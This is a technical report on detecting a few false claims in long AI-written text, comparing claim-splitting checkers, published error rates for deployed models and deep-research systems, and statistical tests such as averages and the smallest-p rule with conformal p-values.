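# Detecting a few false claims in long AI-written text

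## Claims, responses and the three questions a factuality check can answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in which some statements are false. Factuality checking is the attempt to identify which ones. For a one-line answer, the task is to compare it with a reliable source. Long answers are harder to check. A report from a "deep research" system, which searches the web and writes up what it finds, can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and according to *DeepFact* (2026) a single difficult one can take hours to settle. Errors in such a report may also be few. If 198 of 200 statements are true, a reader who checks a dozen at random has about an 88% chance of finding no errors.

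A response is the whole text that a model returns to one request. A claim is one statement in the response that a reader could check on its own. A response contains n claims, of which k are false. A checker is any program or model that gives a claim a verdict or a suspicion score. A claim-level check judges each claim separately and keeps a result for each, while a response-level check gives one result for the whole response.

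### Splitting a response and verifying the pieces

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure that most claim-level checks still follow. They asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

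The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts each, depending on the system, and human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure. In the simplest version that uses evidence, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages for a fact, gives a language model the passages and the fact followed by "True or False?", and labels the fact by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. The probabilities are worth keeping because they can also serve as a suspicion score, which distinguishes a claim that easily passed as "true" from one that barely did. The statistical methods for sparse errors need scores that show this difference.

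Two successors extended the procedure beyond biographies. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a language-model agent to split the response into facts, run web searches for each one and judge support from the results, according to the summary in *ElementCheck* (2026). *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove or disprove, uses each claim as a Google query, and has a model judge it against up to ten search results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to score five methods of training models for factuality. All these checkers verify each claim independently. The newer agent in *EAVer* (2026) instead groups related claims, decides whether to search based on its confidence, and stores evidence for reuse.

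The splitting step also warrants some suspicion, because it determines n. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a passage on Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Such overlap can turn one mistake in the original text into several false claims, while trivial claims ("3.2 is a number" is another of their examples) increase the number of true ones. Both n and k therefore depend on the splitter as well as the response.

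### Unsupported claims and false claims

A checker compares a claim with the evidence it has found, which may neither support nor contradict the claim. A prompt in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the source text states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" contradicts the source, while "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported because the source gives no prices.

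In practice, most unsupported claims may be like the banana-price one, with evidence that neither supports nor contradicts them. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The annotators found support for 176 and a contradiction for nine, and judged the other 135 inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so these counts imply that the evidence contradicted about 6% of the unsupported claims (9 of 144). Some of the inconclusive claims were presumably false too, but the labels don't show how many.

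Other checkers keep the categories separate but score them in different ways. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels statements Right, Wrong or Unknown and reports the share of all statements that are Right, so an Unknown lowers the score as much as a Wrong. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) leaves claims labelled "Not known" out of the score. Suppose a response has 200 claims, of which the evidence confirms 190, contradicts two and neither confirms nor contradicts eight. The first method gives 95% and the second gives 99%. A count of unsupported claims is therefore a poor substitute for k.

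### From many verdicts to one result

Most published evaluations report a single result per response, and they reach it in one of three ways.

The most common measure is an average. Min and colleagues calculate each response's factual precision by dividing the number of supported facts by the total number of facts, then average over responses. If the checker makes no mistakes and the unsupported claims are exactly the false ones, a response with n claims, k of them false, has a factual precision of (n − k)/n. Based on human labels, the average was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. The formula gives every fact the same weight, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption.

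An any-error verdict uses the same labels but is stricter, because one non-factual claim makes the whole response non-factual. The annotation scheme in *FacTool* (2023) follows this rule. *OpenFactCheck* (Iqbal, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports both a percentage and an any-error verdict. An input with one supported and one refuted claim gets a credibility of 50% and an overall judgement of "False". *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) also reports both, but applies the any-error verdict only to claims that are vital to the user's question.

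Min and colleagues objected that a strict rule of this sort would, for example, give a score of zero both to a text with 66.7% of its facts supported and to one with 10%. That is a good argument when every text is full of errors, as in 2023. It is much weaker for reports with zero, one or two false claims in 200, where the average barely changes and the important difference is whether a report has any errors at all.

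The remaining method is to ask a judge for one verdict on the whole text. Jacovi and colleagues give a language model the source document, the user's request and the full response. The response counts as "not accurate" if the judge finds even one informative claim that is not grounded in the prompt. A model's score is the percentage of its responses that pass, averaged over three judge models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule but uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges.

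In principle, the judge applies the same standard as the any-error verdict, but it can return its verdict without listing the claims. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates, some of which require the judge to label the response sentence by sentence. For two of their three judges, verdicts agreed best with human labels under a template of this kind. The sentence labels are close to a claim-level check, but the leaderboard reduces them to a single yes-or-no verdict per response. Anyone who wants to know where the error is would have to go back to the labels.

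### Detection, location and estimation

People use a factuality check to answer at least three questions. Detection is deciding whether the response contains any false claims (k > 0). An editor choosing between publishing a report and sending it back needs only that. Location is deciding which claims are false, which the person correcting the report has to know. Estimation is working out what share of the claims is false (k/n), which a laboratory wants to know when comparing two models over thousands of responses.

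A checker can do well at one of these and badly at another. Min and colleagues saw this when they compared automated checkers with their human labels. ChatGPT with retrieved passages judged individual facts better than a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA combined with a second scoring method. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were passing facts that Wikipedia did not support. On the biographies that ChatGPT had written, it estimated a factual precision of 65.1%, against the human figure of 58.3%. The LLaMA combination made mistakes in both directions that largely cancelled out, so its estimate was 58.7%. On PerplexityAI's biographies, however, the LLaMA combination's estimate was about ten points too low, while ChatGPT's was within one point.

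This kind of cancellation does not help locate false claims. If a response has 200 claims, two of them false, and a checker flags two true claims but passes both false ones, its estimate of the false share is exactly right, at 1%. It also answers the detection question correctly, by luck. But an editor who deletes the two flagged claims removes two true statements and leaves both errors in place.

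The questions also differ in how much evidence they need. Someone who can confidently name a false claim has also detected that the response contains one. But detection is sometimes possible when naming is not, because a response may contain more moderately suspicious claims than chance would produce even though no single claim is suspicious enough to name. Statisticians treat the two as separate problems. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) distinguish a test of whether a batch of observations contains any outliers from a procedure that identifies the outliers while limiting the share of wrong picks.

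### Null hypotheses and p-values

Their framework applies to claims with little change. A null hypothesis is the default assumption that a test may reject. For a single claim, the null hypothesis is that the claim is true, and for detection it is that every claim in the response is true.

The checker supplies a suspicion score for each claim, but a raw score of, say, 0.8 means nothing until one knows how true claims score. A p-value provides the comparison. It is the chance that a true claim would look at least as suspicious as this one. To estimate it, one takes a calibration set: m claims already known to be true, which the same checker has scored. The p-value of a new claim is then

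**p = (1 + number of true calibration claims scoring at least as suspicious) / (m + 1)**

If two of 999 calibration claims look at least as suspicious as the new one, p is 3/1000, or 0.003. Bates and colleagues give the formula for outliers that receive low scores, so the comparison is reversed for suspicion scores.

The formula gives the new claim's rank, divided by m + 1, when its score and the m calibration scores are sorted together from most to least suspicious. The 1 in the numerator counts the new claim itself. If the new claim is true and is the same sort of claim as those in the calibration set, it is equally likely to land at each of the m + 1 ranks. Such a claim therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other cutoff. Statisticians call a p-value with this property valid. A poor checker still yields valid p-values, but it gives false claims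 p-values much like those of true ones.

The guarantee requires the calibration claims to resemble the true claims in the response, and p can never fall below 1/(m + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also points out that the p-values in a response are dependent because they all come from one calibration set.

The chance that a claim is true depends on how common false claims are, which the p-value formula does not include. A p-value of 0.003 therefore does not mean that the claim has a 0.3% chance of being true.

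Flagging a claim means marking it as suspected false. A false alarm is either a flag on a true claim or an alarm on a response that contains no false claims. Power is the probability of raising an alarm when false claims are present. It is meaningful only at a fixed false-alarm rate, because a useless checker that raises an alarm on every response would have perfect power. A fair comparison of two methods sets both to the same false-alarm rate, commonly 5%, and then compares how often each catches a response that contains false claims.

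### A report with two false claims

In an invented example, a model writes a report of 200 claims, two of which are false. A checker scores all 200, and the formula converts the scores into p-values. The table below shows the five smallest; the other 195 are all larger than 0.03. The middle column assumes a calibration set of 9,999 true claims, the smallest set that allows a p-value of 0.0001.

| p-value | Calibration claims at least as suspicious (of 9,999) | The claim is in fact |
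|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | false |
| 0.0004 | 3 | false |
| 0.003 | 29 | true |
| 0.02 | 199 | true |
| 0.03 | 299 | true |

The checker did well here, ranking both false claims at the top of the list. But the user sees only the first two columns and has to decide how far down the list to flag claims. The textbook rule for a single test is to flag any claim with a p-value of 0.05 or less. In a report with 198 true claims, that rule would produce about ten false alarms on average (198 × 0.05).

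The p-value of 0.003 would be strong evidence against that claim if it were the only one checked, since only three true claims in a thousand get a p-value that low. But if all 200 claims in a report were true and their p-values independent, the chance that at least one would be 0.003 or smaller is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%.

For this report, the correct answers are yes for the detection question, the first two rows of the table for the location question, and 1% for the false share. Averaging the labels gives a factual precision of 99%, even if the checker labels every claim correctly.

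## How rare false claims are: published counts from deployed models and long reports

The invented report above had two false claims in 200. Real responses may have a higher or lower rate, and their errors may be spread evenly across responses or concentrated in a few. The choice of checking method depends on this rate, how the errors are spread, and whether the rate changes as responses get longer.

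### Two error rates for GPT-5

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the safety and reliability tests it ran. The factuality test in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response, checked them for errors, and classed each error as minor or major. OpenAI reported the share of claims with an error of either kind (the claim-level rate) and the share of responses with at least one major error (the response-level rate).

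The first three columns of figures in the table below come from the card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is this report's calculation. The reasoning version of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3, and the faster version, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent (calculated) |
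|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

gpt-5-thinking averages 7.2 correct claims per response, and 95.5% of its claims are correct, so a response has about 7.5 claims (7.2/0.955), of which 0.34 are wrong on average. If every response had 7.5 claims and each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, 29% of responses would contain an error (1 − 0.955^7.5). OpenAI's published response-level error rate is only 4.8%. For o3, the same calculation gives 70%, while the published rate is 22.0%.

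The gap has two main explanations. The response-level rate leaves out minor errors, and errors may also cluster, which would leave more responses without any. If errors are independent, about one wrong claim in seven must be major to produce the 4.8%. If every error is major, all the wrong claims must be in 4.8% of the responses, at about seven each (0.34/0.048). Nearly every claim in those responses would then be wrong, so clustering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the published figures allow any mixture of the two. Separating them would require either the share of claims with a major error or the share of responses with any error.

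Differences in length also explain a little of the gap. If half of the responses contained no factual claims and the other half contained 15 each, independent errors would affect about 25% of responses instead of 29%.

The grader also makes mistakes. OpenAI had people judge claims the grader had extracted, and they disagreed with the grader on 25% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. But the grader marked only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong, and if people marked no more than that, the two could disagree on at most 9%. The claims people checked therefore probably came from text with many more errors, and the 75% agreement is little evidence of how well the grader works when one claim in 20 is false. If it wrongly marked just 2% of true claims, those mistakes would make up more than 40% of the errors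 reported for gpt-5-thinking.

The rate also varies with the prompts and the grading method. OpenAI ran a separate test on two public sets of prompts: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular objects or concepts, and the biography prompts of Min and colleagues. o3 graded the answers by listing the relevant claims and checking them in batches of ten. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 0.7% to 1.0% and o3 had 4.5% to 5.7%, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking's rate on biographies was 3.7%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

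With browsing, the same model gets about 1% of claims wrong on one test and 4.5% on another. At those rates, a response with 200 claims would contain about two or nine false claims, respectively.

### Later system cards

OpenAI reported both measures again for GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025). It found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five subject areas, including tax, law and current events.

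OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2's ChatGPT answers had no errors when the model could search, and 88.0% when it could not. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 91.2% and 87.3%. About one GPT-5.2 answer in 16 therefore contained an error with search, and about one in eight without it. The announcement refers only to "errors", whereas the system card published the same day counts responses with a major error, so it is unclear whether these figures include minor ones.

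OpenAI notes in the announcement that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. If errors were independent, with 1% of claims wrong and 7.5 claims per response, about 7% of responses would contain an error, close to the 6.1% implied by the announcement. This is only weak evidence against strong clustering of errors, because the 1% is an upper limit for selected subjects and the 7.5 comes from a different model. Still, it makes gpt-5-thinking's nearly equal rates of 4.5% and 4.8% look unusual.

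By August 2026, OpenAI had changed both the prompts and the response-level measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports the share of responses with at least one factual error, not just those with a major one. Leaving out minor errors could therefore no longer explain a gap between the published rate and the rate calculated by assuming that errors occur independently.

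OpenAI chose all three of the card's prompt sets to be hard:

- conversations from ChatGPT that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI reports the results as reductions relative to GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the others. A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 2.5% to 1%. OpenAI also warns that even the absolute error rates on these sets do not measure how common errors are in everyday use.

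In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the specific error the user had reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. It expects the absolute error rates in this test to be much higher than in production.

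Testing on flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. An earlier model failed in these conversations, so a new model that is equally accurate overall but fails on different questions will make fewer errors on them. The comparison with Sol has this bias to the extent that Sol made the flagged errors.

### Precision in longer responses

OpenAI's figures are averages over responses of different lengths. To measure the effect of length itself, Zhao, Liu and colleagues kept the model and topics the same and varied the requested length in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' dataset and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Each request specified a length of about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

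Their checker compares each atomic fact with a Wikipedia page and, if the page does not support it, runs one Google search. A fact that neither source supports counts as an error, so the errors include some true facts. On 786 facts from biographies, the checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore.

Factual precision fell as responses got longer. For biographies, it was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The checker's disagreement with humans (10.7%) is larger than either decline, so the exact levels are uncertain. The decline is harder to attribute to the checker, because it used the same procedure at every length.

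These averages understate how much accuracy falls in the additional text. Suppose the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, and the first 100 words of a longer biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography. Then the second 100 words have a precision of 89.9% (2 × 92.2 − 94.5), and words 201 to 500 have a precision of 89.4%. On these assumptions, the error rate nearly doubles after the first 100 words, from 5.5% to about 10%, then hardly rises. A 500-word biography has nearly nine times as many false facts as a 100-word one, although it is only five times as long.

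Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

Making the first sentence of each biography less accurate did not lower the overall accuracy of the text GPT-4o wrote after it. The researchers altered the first sentence, for example by giving a wrong birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there. This lowered the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence lost only half a point, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall than in the unaltered version (91.2% against 90.8%).

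**Long context.** The model might become less accurate because it has more preceding text to keep track of. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life or personal life, then a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the career section's precision only from 92.50% to 92.26%. Lengthening the personal-life section raised it slightly.

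The model might state what it knows best first and then move on to less certain details, which is called facts exhaustion. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, combining the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at equal length. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when the model could switch topics. For early life and personal life, it was 85.4% with the switch and 82.5% without it.

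The last experiment shows that the model is less accurate when it has to write more about one topic. The explanation based on the model's knowledge is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues could not inspect what GPT-4o knows. If it is correct, accuracy should decline less for a system that can look up more facts as it writes, but they did not test this.

### How errors cluster

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether errors cluster. They marked each supported fact in a biography as 0 and each unsupported fact as 1, then calculated the correlation between facts a given number of positions apart. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart.

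They call this effect weak, but it matters when errors are rare. If 10% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive facts means that a fact has a 19% chance of being wrong when the previous one is wrong, and a 9% chance when the previous one is right. Some of this correlation may come from the splitting step, which can turn one mistake into several neighbouring false facts.

Clustering of this kind is much too weak to explain the gap in OpenAI's figures. If each of gpt-5-thinking's claims depended on the previous one with a correlation of 0.1, about 27% of responses would contain an error, instead of 29%. The rate would come near 4.8% only if minor errors were excluded or if errors clustered differently, with many in some responses and none in most.

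The correlations cannot show whether errors are concentrated in certain responses, because the formula compares each fact with the average of its own response. If half of the biographies had a 20% error rate and the other half 1%, with the errors scattered at random within each biography, the correlations would still be near zero.

Indirect evidence suggests that responses do differ in this way. In 500-word responses, GPT-4o got 9.5% of facts wrong in biographies but only 3.1% in descriptions of other subjects. Accuracy also varies by topic within a biography. When the model wrote 400 words per topic, precision was 86.0% for early life and career combined and 82.5% for early life and personal life combined. If each topic contributed the same number of facts, the career sections were about seven points more accurate than those on personal life. In a collection of responses on easy and hard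 topics, errors will therefore be concentrated in the responses on hard topics.

### Error counts in deep-research reports

Deep-research reports are much longer than the biographies in the length study. Wang and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems between August and November 2025. Their checking agent extracted statements about things such as numbers, dates, events and people, searched the web, and labelled each statement Right, Wrong or Unknown. The table gives averages per report, and the last column divides the Wrong statements by all statements checked.

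| System | Length (thousand characters) | Statements checked | Wrong | Unknown | Share wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 30.8 | 57.9 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 87.0 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 4.8% |
| OpenAI | 41.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 25.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 9.0% |
| Doubao | 48.4 | 80.8 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 9.2% |
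| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | 11.0 | 47.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 11.5% |
| Perplexity | 13.7 | 61.3 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 14.8% |

The systems averaged between two and nine wrong statements per report, so reports without errors were probably uncommon. If errors fell at random across reports, about 16% of DeepSeek's reports, 11% of Manus's and almost none of Perplexity's would be free of errors. These percentages would be higher if the errors were concentrated in fewer reports.

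The agent checked about 4.6 statements per thousand characters in DeepSeek's short reports but only 1.1 in OpenAI's long ones. OpenAI's reports may contain fewer facts for their length, or the agent may have extracted a smaller share of them. If the agent extracted a smaller share, the true number of errors per report is higher than the table shows.

Four experts labelled 80 of the statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73%. Wang and colleagues had another expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, review 20 of the disagreements, and the agent was right in 70% of them. However, the comparison treated Wrong and Unknown as one category, so it shows roughly how well the agent recognises supported statements, but not whether it can tell a false statement from one it could not verify. The counts of wrong statements depend on that distinction.

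Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, paired each claim in reports from four systems with each source cited for it. They had a language model judge whether the source supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. The average number of pairs per report ranged from 25 for Perplexity to 117 for Qwen. The source fully supported the claim in 55% of pairs for Gemini, 56% for Perplexity, 69% for Qwen and 71% for OpenAI.

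Fan and colleagues also published an average score that counts full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. Subtracting this average from the share of fully supported pairs gives the share with no support, which is about 9% for Gemini, 14% each for Perplexity and Qwen, and 22% for OpenAI. OpenAI's system had the highest shares of both fully supported pairs and pairs with no support.

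An unsupported claim can be true and a cited page can be mistaken, so these figures are not rates of false claims. For OpenAI's system, Wang and colleagues labelled about 6% of statements as wrong, while Fan and colleagues found that 29% of pairs lacked full support. The two studies used different questions and reports, but a difference this large suggests that the number of citation problems is a poor estimate of the number of false claims.

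### A fixed share, a growing share or a fixed handful

As a response gets longer, the number of false claims could stay at one or two, grow in proportion to the length, or grow faster. This matters because a detection method that works when 1% of claims are false may fail when there are always exactly two, however long the response is.

The length study is evidence that the number of false claims grows with the length of the text instead of staying at a fixed handful. In GPT-4o's biographies, the number of false facts grew faster than the number of words, so their share increased. Most of that increase came early, and after the first 100 words the error rate was fairly steady at about 10%. Switching topics also made the text more accurate. A report that gets longer by covering more subjects may therefore keep a roughly fixed share of false claims, while the share may grow in a report that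 goes further into a single subject.

The deep-research counts also fit a constant share of false statements better than a constant number, though they are weaker evidence. Across the nine systems, the number of statements is almost uncorrelated with the share that is wrong (−0.07) and moderately correlated with the number that is wrong (0.5). But the systems differ in more than the length of their reports. A better test would have one system answer the same questions at several lengths, as Zhao and colleagues did, but with reports of thousands of words instead of 500.

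The most reasonable working assumption for long reports is therefore that a fixed share of claims is false, but the size of that share is much less certain. A report with 200 claims would contain between 8 and 30 false ones at the rates Wang and colleagues measured in 2025. It would contain two, as in the invented example, at the 1% rate gpt-5-thinking achieved on biographies with browsing. A report with 1,000 claims would contain ten at that 1% rate, and the rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep the number at two.

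## What happens to averages and alarm rules as a response grows

As a report grows, both an average score and a rule based on the most suspicious claim get worse at detecting false claims if the number of false claims stays small and fixed, but better if a fixed share of the claims is false. With a good checker, the rule works much better than the average in both cases. These results come from calculation, not experiment, and depend heavily on how well the checker separates false claims from true ones.

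### How an average dilutes a false claim

When every label is correct, a response with n claims, k of them false, has a factual precision of (n − k)/n, so each false claim lowers it by 1/n. One false claim lowers precision by 5 percentage points in a response of 20 claims, 0.5 points in 200 and 0.05 points in 2,000. When Wanner and colleagues falsified the key fact in answers of about 29 claims, precision fell by 4.8 points, which is of the same order as the 3.4 points expected from one false claim in 29.

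Real checkers give some true claims high suspicion scores, so the effect of the false claims has to stand out from the random variation among the true ones. If the checker never made mistakes, every clean report would score exactly 100%, and even a slightly lower score would prove that a report contained an error.

A simple model illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that suspicion scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for true claims and on 3 for false ones. The separation δ is then 3. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, use the same model for rare signals in general, with separations of 2 or 3 in mind.

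In this model, k false claims raise the average of the n scores by kδ/n. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the average's signal, measured in standard deviations:

**signal of the average = kδ/√n**

Adding true claims to a report reduces the random variation in its average score, but it reduces the effect of the false claims faster. To keep false alarms at 5%, the rule can sound the alarm only when the average is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its expected value for a clean report. Suppose k of the n claims are false, and each false claim's expected score is δ standard deviations above a true claim's. The rule's power, or its chance of flagging the report, is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − kδ/√n. For two false claims in 200, with δ = 3, kδ/√n is 6/14.1,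 or 0.42, and the power is 11%, compared with 5% for an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

### Looking for the most suspicious claim

The smallest-p rule, which statisticians call Bonferroni's test, doesn't use the average. In a response with n claims, it raises an alarm if any claim has a p-value of 0.05/n or less. The invented report with two false claims in 200 would trigger it, because its smallest p-value is 0.0001, which is below the cutoff of 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

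In *STATS 300C*, notes on a Stanford course taught by Emmanuel Candès, Lin (2025) explains why the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. Each of the n true claims has at most a 0.05/n chance of crossing the cutoff, and these chances add up to at most 0.05. This holds whether or not the claims are independent. If they are, the rate is about 4.9%, so the rule is only slightly stricter than it needs to be.

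In the model, a p-value of 0.00025 corresponds to a score of 3.48. A false claim scores 3 on average and exceeds 3.48 about 32% of the time, so at least one of two false claims exceeds it 53% of the time. A true claim occasionally sets off the alarm instead, which brings the power to 55%.

Under this rule, extra true claims make false ones harder to detect only by raising the cutoff, from a score of 2.81 at 20 claims to 3.48 at 200 and 4.06 at 2,000. They don't dilute the false claims' scores the way they do in an average.

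### A fixed number against a fixed share

The table gives the calculated power of both rules at a 5% false-alarm rate, with a separation of 3.

| Assumption | Claims | False claims | Power of the average | Power of the smallest-p rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two false claims | 20 | 2 | 38% | 83% |
| | 200 | 2 | 11% | 55% |
| | 2,000 | 2 | 6.5% | 31% |
| Always 1% false | 200 | 2 | 11% | 55% |
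| | 1,000 | 10 | 24% | 88% |
| | 2,000 | 20 | 38% | 96% |

When the number of false claims stays at two, a hundredfold increase in length leaves the average barely better than chance. The smallest-p rule loses more than half of its power but still catches nearly a third of the reports. When 1% of the claims are false, going from 200 to 2,000 claims strengthens both rules, whereas the same increase weakened them when the number of false claims was fixed. The effect of length on detection therefore depends on how fast the number of false claims grows with the text.

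The average keeps the same power as a response grows if the number of false claims grows with the square root of the length. If a report grows from 200 claims to 2,000, the number of false claims must rise from two to about six for the average to keep its power of 11%. For the smallest-p rule to keep its power of 55%, the number must rise to about five. If the share of false claims stays at 1%, the longer report has 20, which is more than enough for both.

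The average is still useful only in very long reports. When 1% of claims are false, it needs about 6,900 claims to reach 80% power, whereas the smallest-p rule needs between 600 and 700.

The counts of false claims from deployed models fit a fixed share of all claims better than a fixed number per report, so for a given model, longer reports should usually be easier to catch. Detection gets harder as models improve and that share falls. If a new model cuts the share from 1% to 0.1%, a 2,000-claim report has two false claims instead of 20, and power falls from 96% to 31% for the smallest-p rule and from 38% to 6.5% for the average.

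The smallest-p rule needs a large calibration set of claims known to be true, because a p-value can't go below 1/(m + 1) when the set has m claims. The rule can never raise an alarm on a 200-claim report if the set has fewer than 3,999 claims, or on a 2,000-claim report if it has fewer than 39,999.

The average can also fail when scores are not independent. For example, a checker may give inflated scores to all the true claims about one topic. If every pair of scores in a 200-claim report had a correlation of 0.05, an average with the usual cutoff would raise a false alarm on 31% of clean reports instead of 5%, while the smallest-p rule would stay within its limit.

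### Spot checks

People often check a long report by picking a few claims, but dilution also weakens these spot checks. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) tests this with sets of 10 to 80 claims from FEVEROUS, a benchmark of claims labelled against text and tables. Each unreliable set contains one, two or five false or unsupported claims, and the rest are true. An audit draws three, five or ten claims at random and passes the set if the evidence supports every claim drawn.

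Because the labels are given, the chance that a bad set passes can be calculated by counting. If a set has two false claims and the audit checks ten claims, that chance is 24% for a set of 20 claims and 76% for a set of 80. If half of all sets are bad, a set that passes has an 81% chance of being good when it has 20 claims, but only 57% when it has 80. Someone who wanted a bad report to pass could therefore pad it with true statements.

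When the share of false claims is fixed, the spot check does somewhat worse as the report grows, while the two alarm rules improve. If 10% of the claims are false, the spot check passes 24% of bad sets at 20 claims and 33% at 80, and the figure levels off near 35%. The auditor reads ten claims however long the report is, so most of the additional false claims go unread.

### How good the checker has to be

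Another way to compare the two rules is to ask what separation each needs to catch half of the reports with two false claims:

| Claims | Separation needed by the average | Separation needed by the smallest-p rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 36.8 | 3.5 |

No plausible checker has a separation of 11.6, let alone 36.8. The separation needed for the average grows with √n, while that needed for the smallest-p rule grows roughly with √(2 log n), which rises very slowly.

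Squaring the scores before adding them helps somewhat, because it gives extreme scores more weight. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that, to detect a single signal among n scores, a sum of squares needs the signal's size to grow with the fourth root of n, while a test based on the largest score needs it to grow with √(2 log n). For two false claims with a separation of 3, the sum of squares has a power of roughly 25% at 200 claims and 9% at 2,000. This is higher than the power of the plain average but far lower than that of the smallest-p rule.

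Sums do better when there are many weak signals, and the smallest-p rule does better when there are a few strong ones. Lin reports simulations with a million scores that show both. With four signals of strength 5.45, the smallest-p rule had about 94% power and the sum of squares about 6%. With 2,400 signals of strength 1.1, the smallest-p rule had about 6% power and the sum of squares about 66%. In the second case, the highest score probably belonged to one of the 997,600 scores without a signal, so the maximum was useless.

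Fact-checking may be closer to the second case than a separation of 3 suggests. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested checkers that have no access to outside evidence. Most of them judge a claim by whether the model repeats it when it answers the prompt again. The best checker for each combination of model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a checker scores a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

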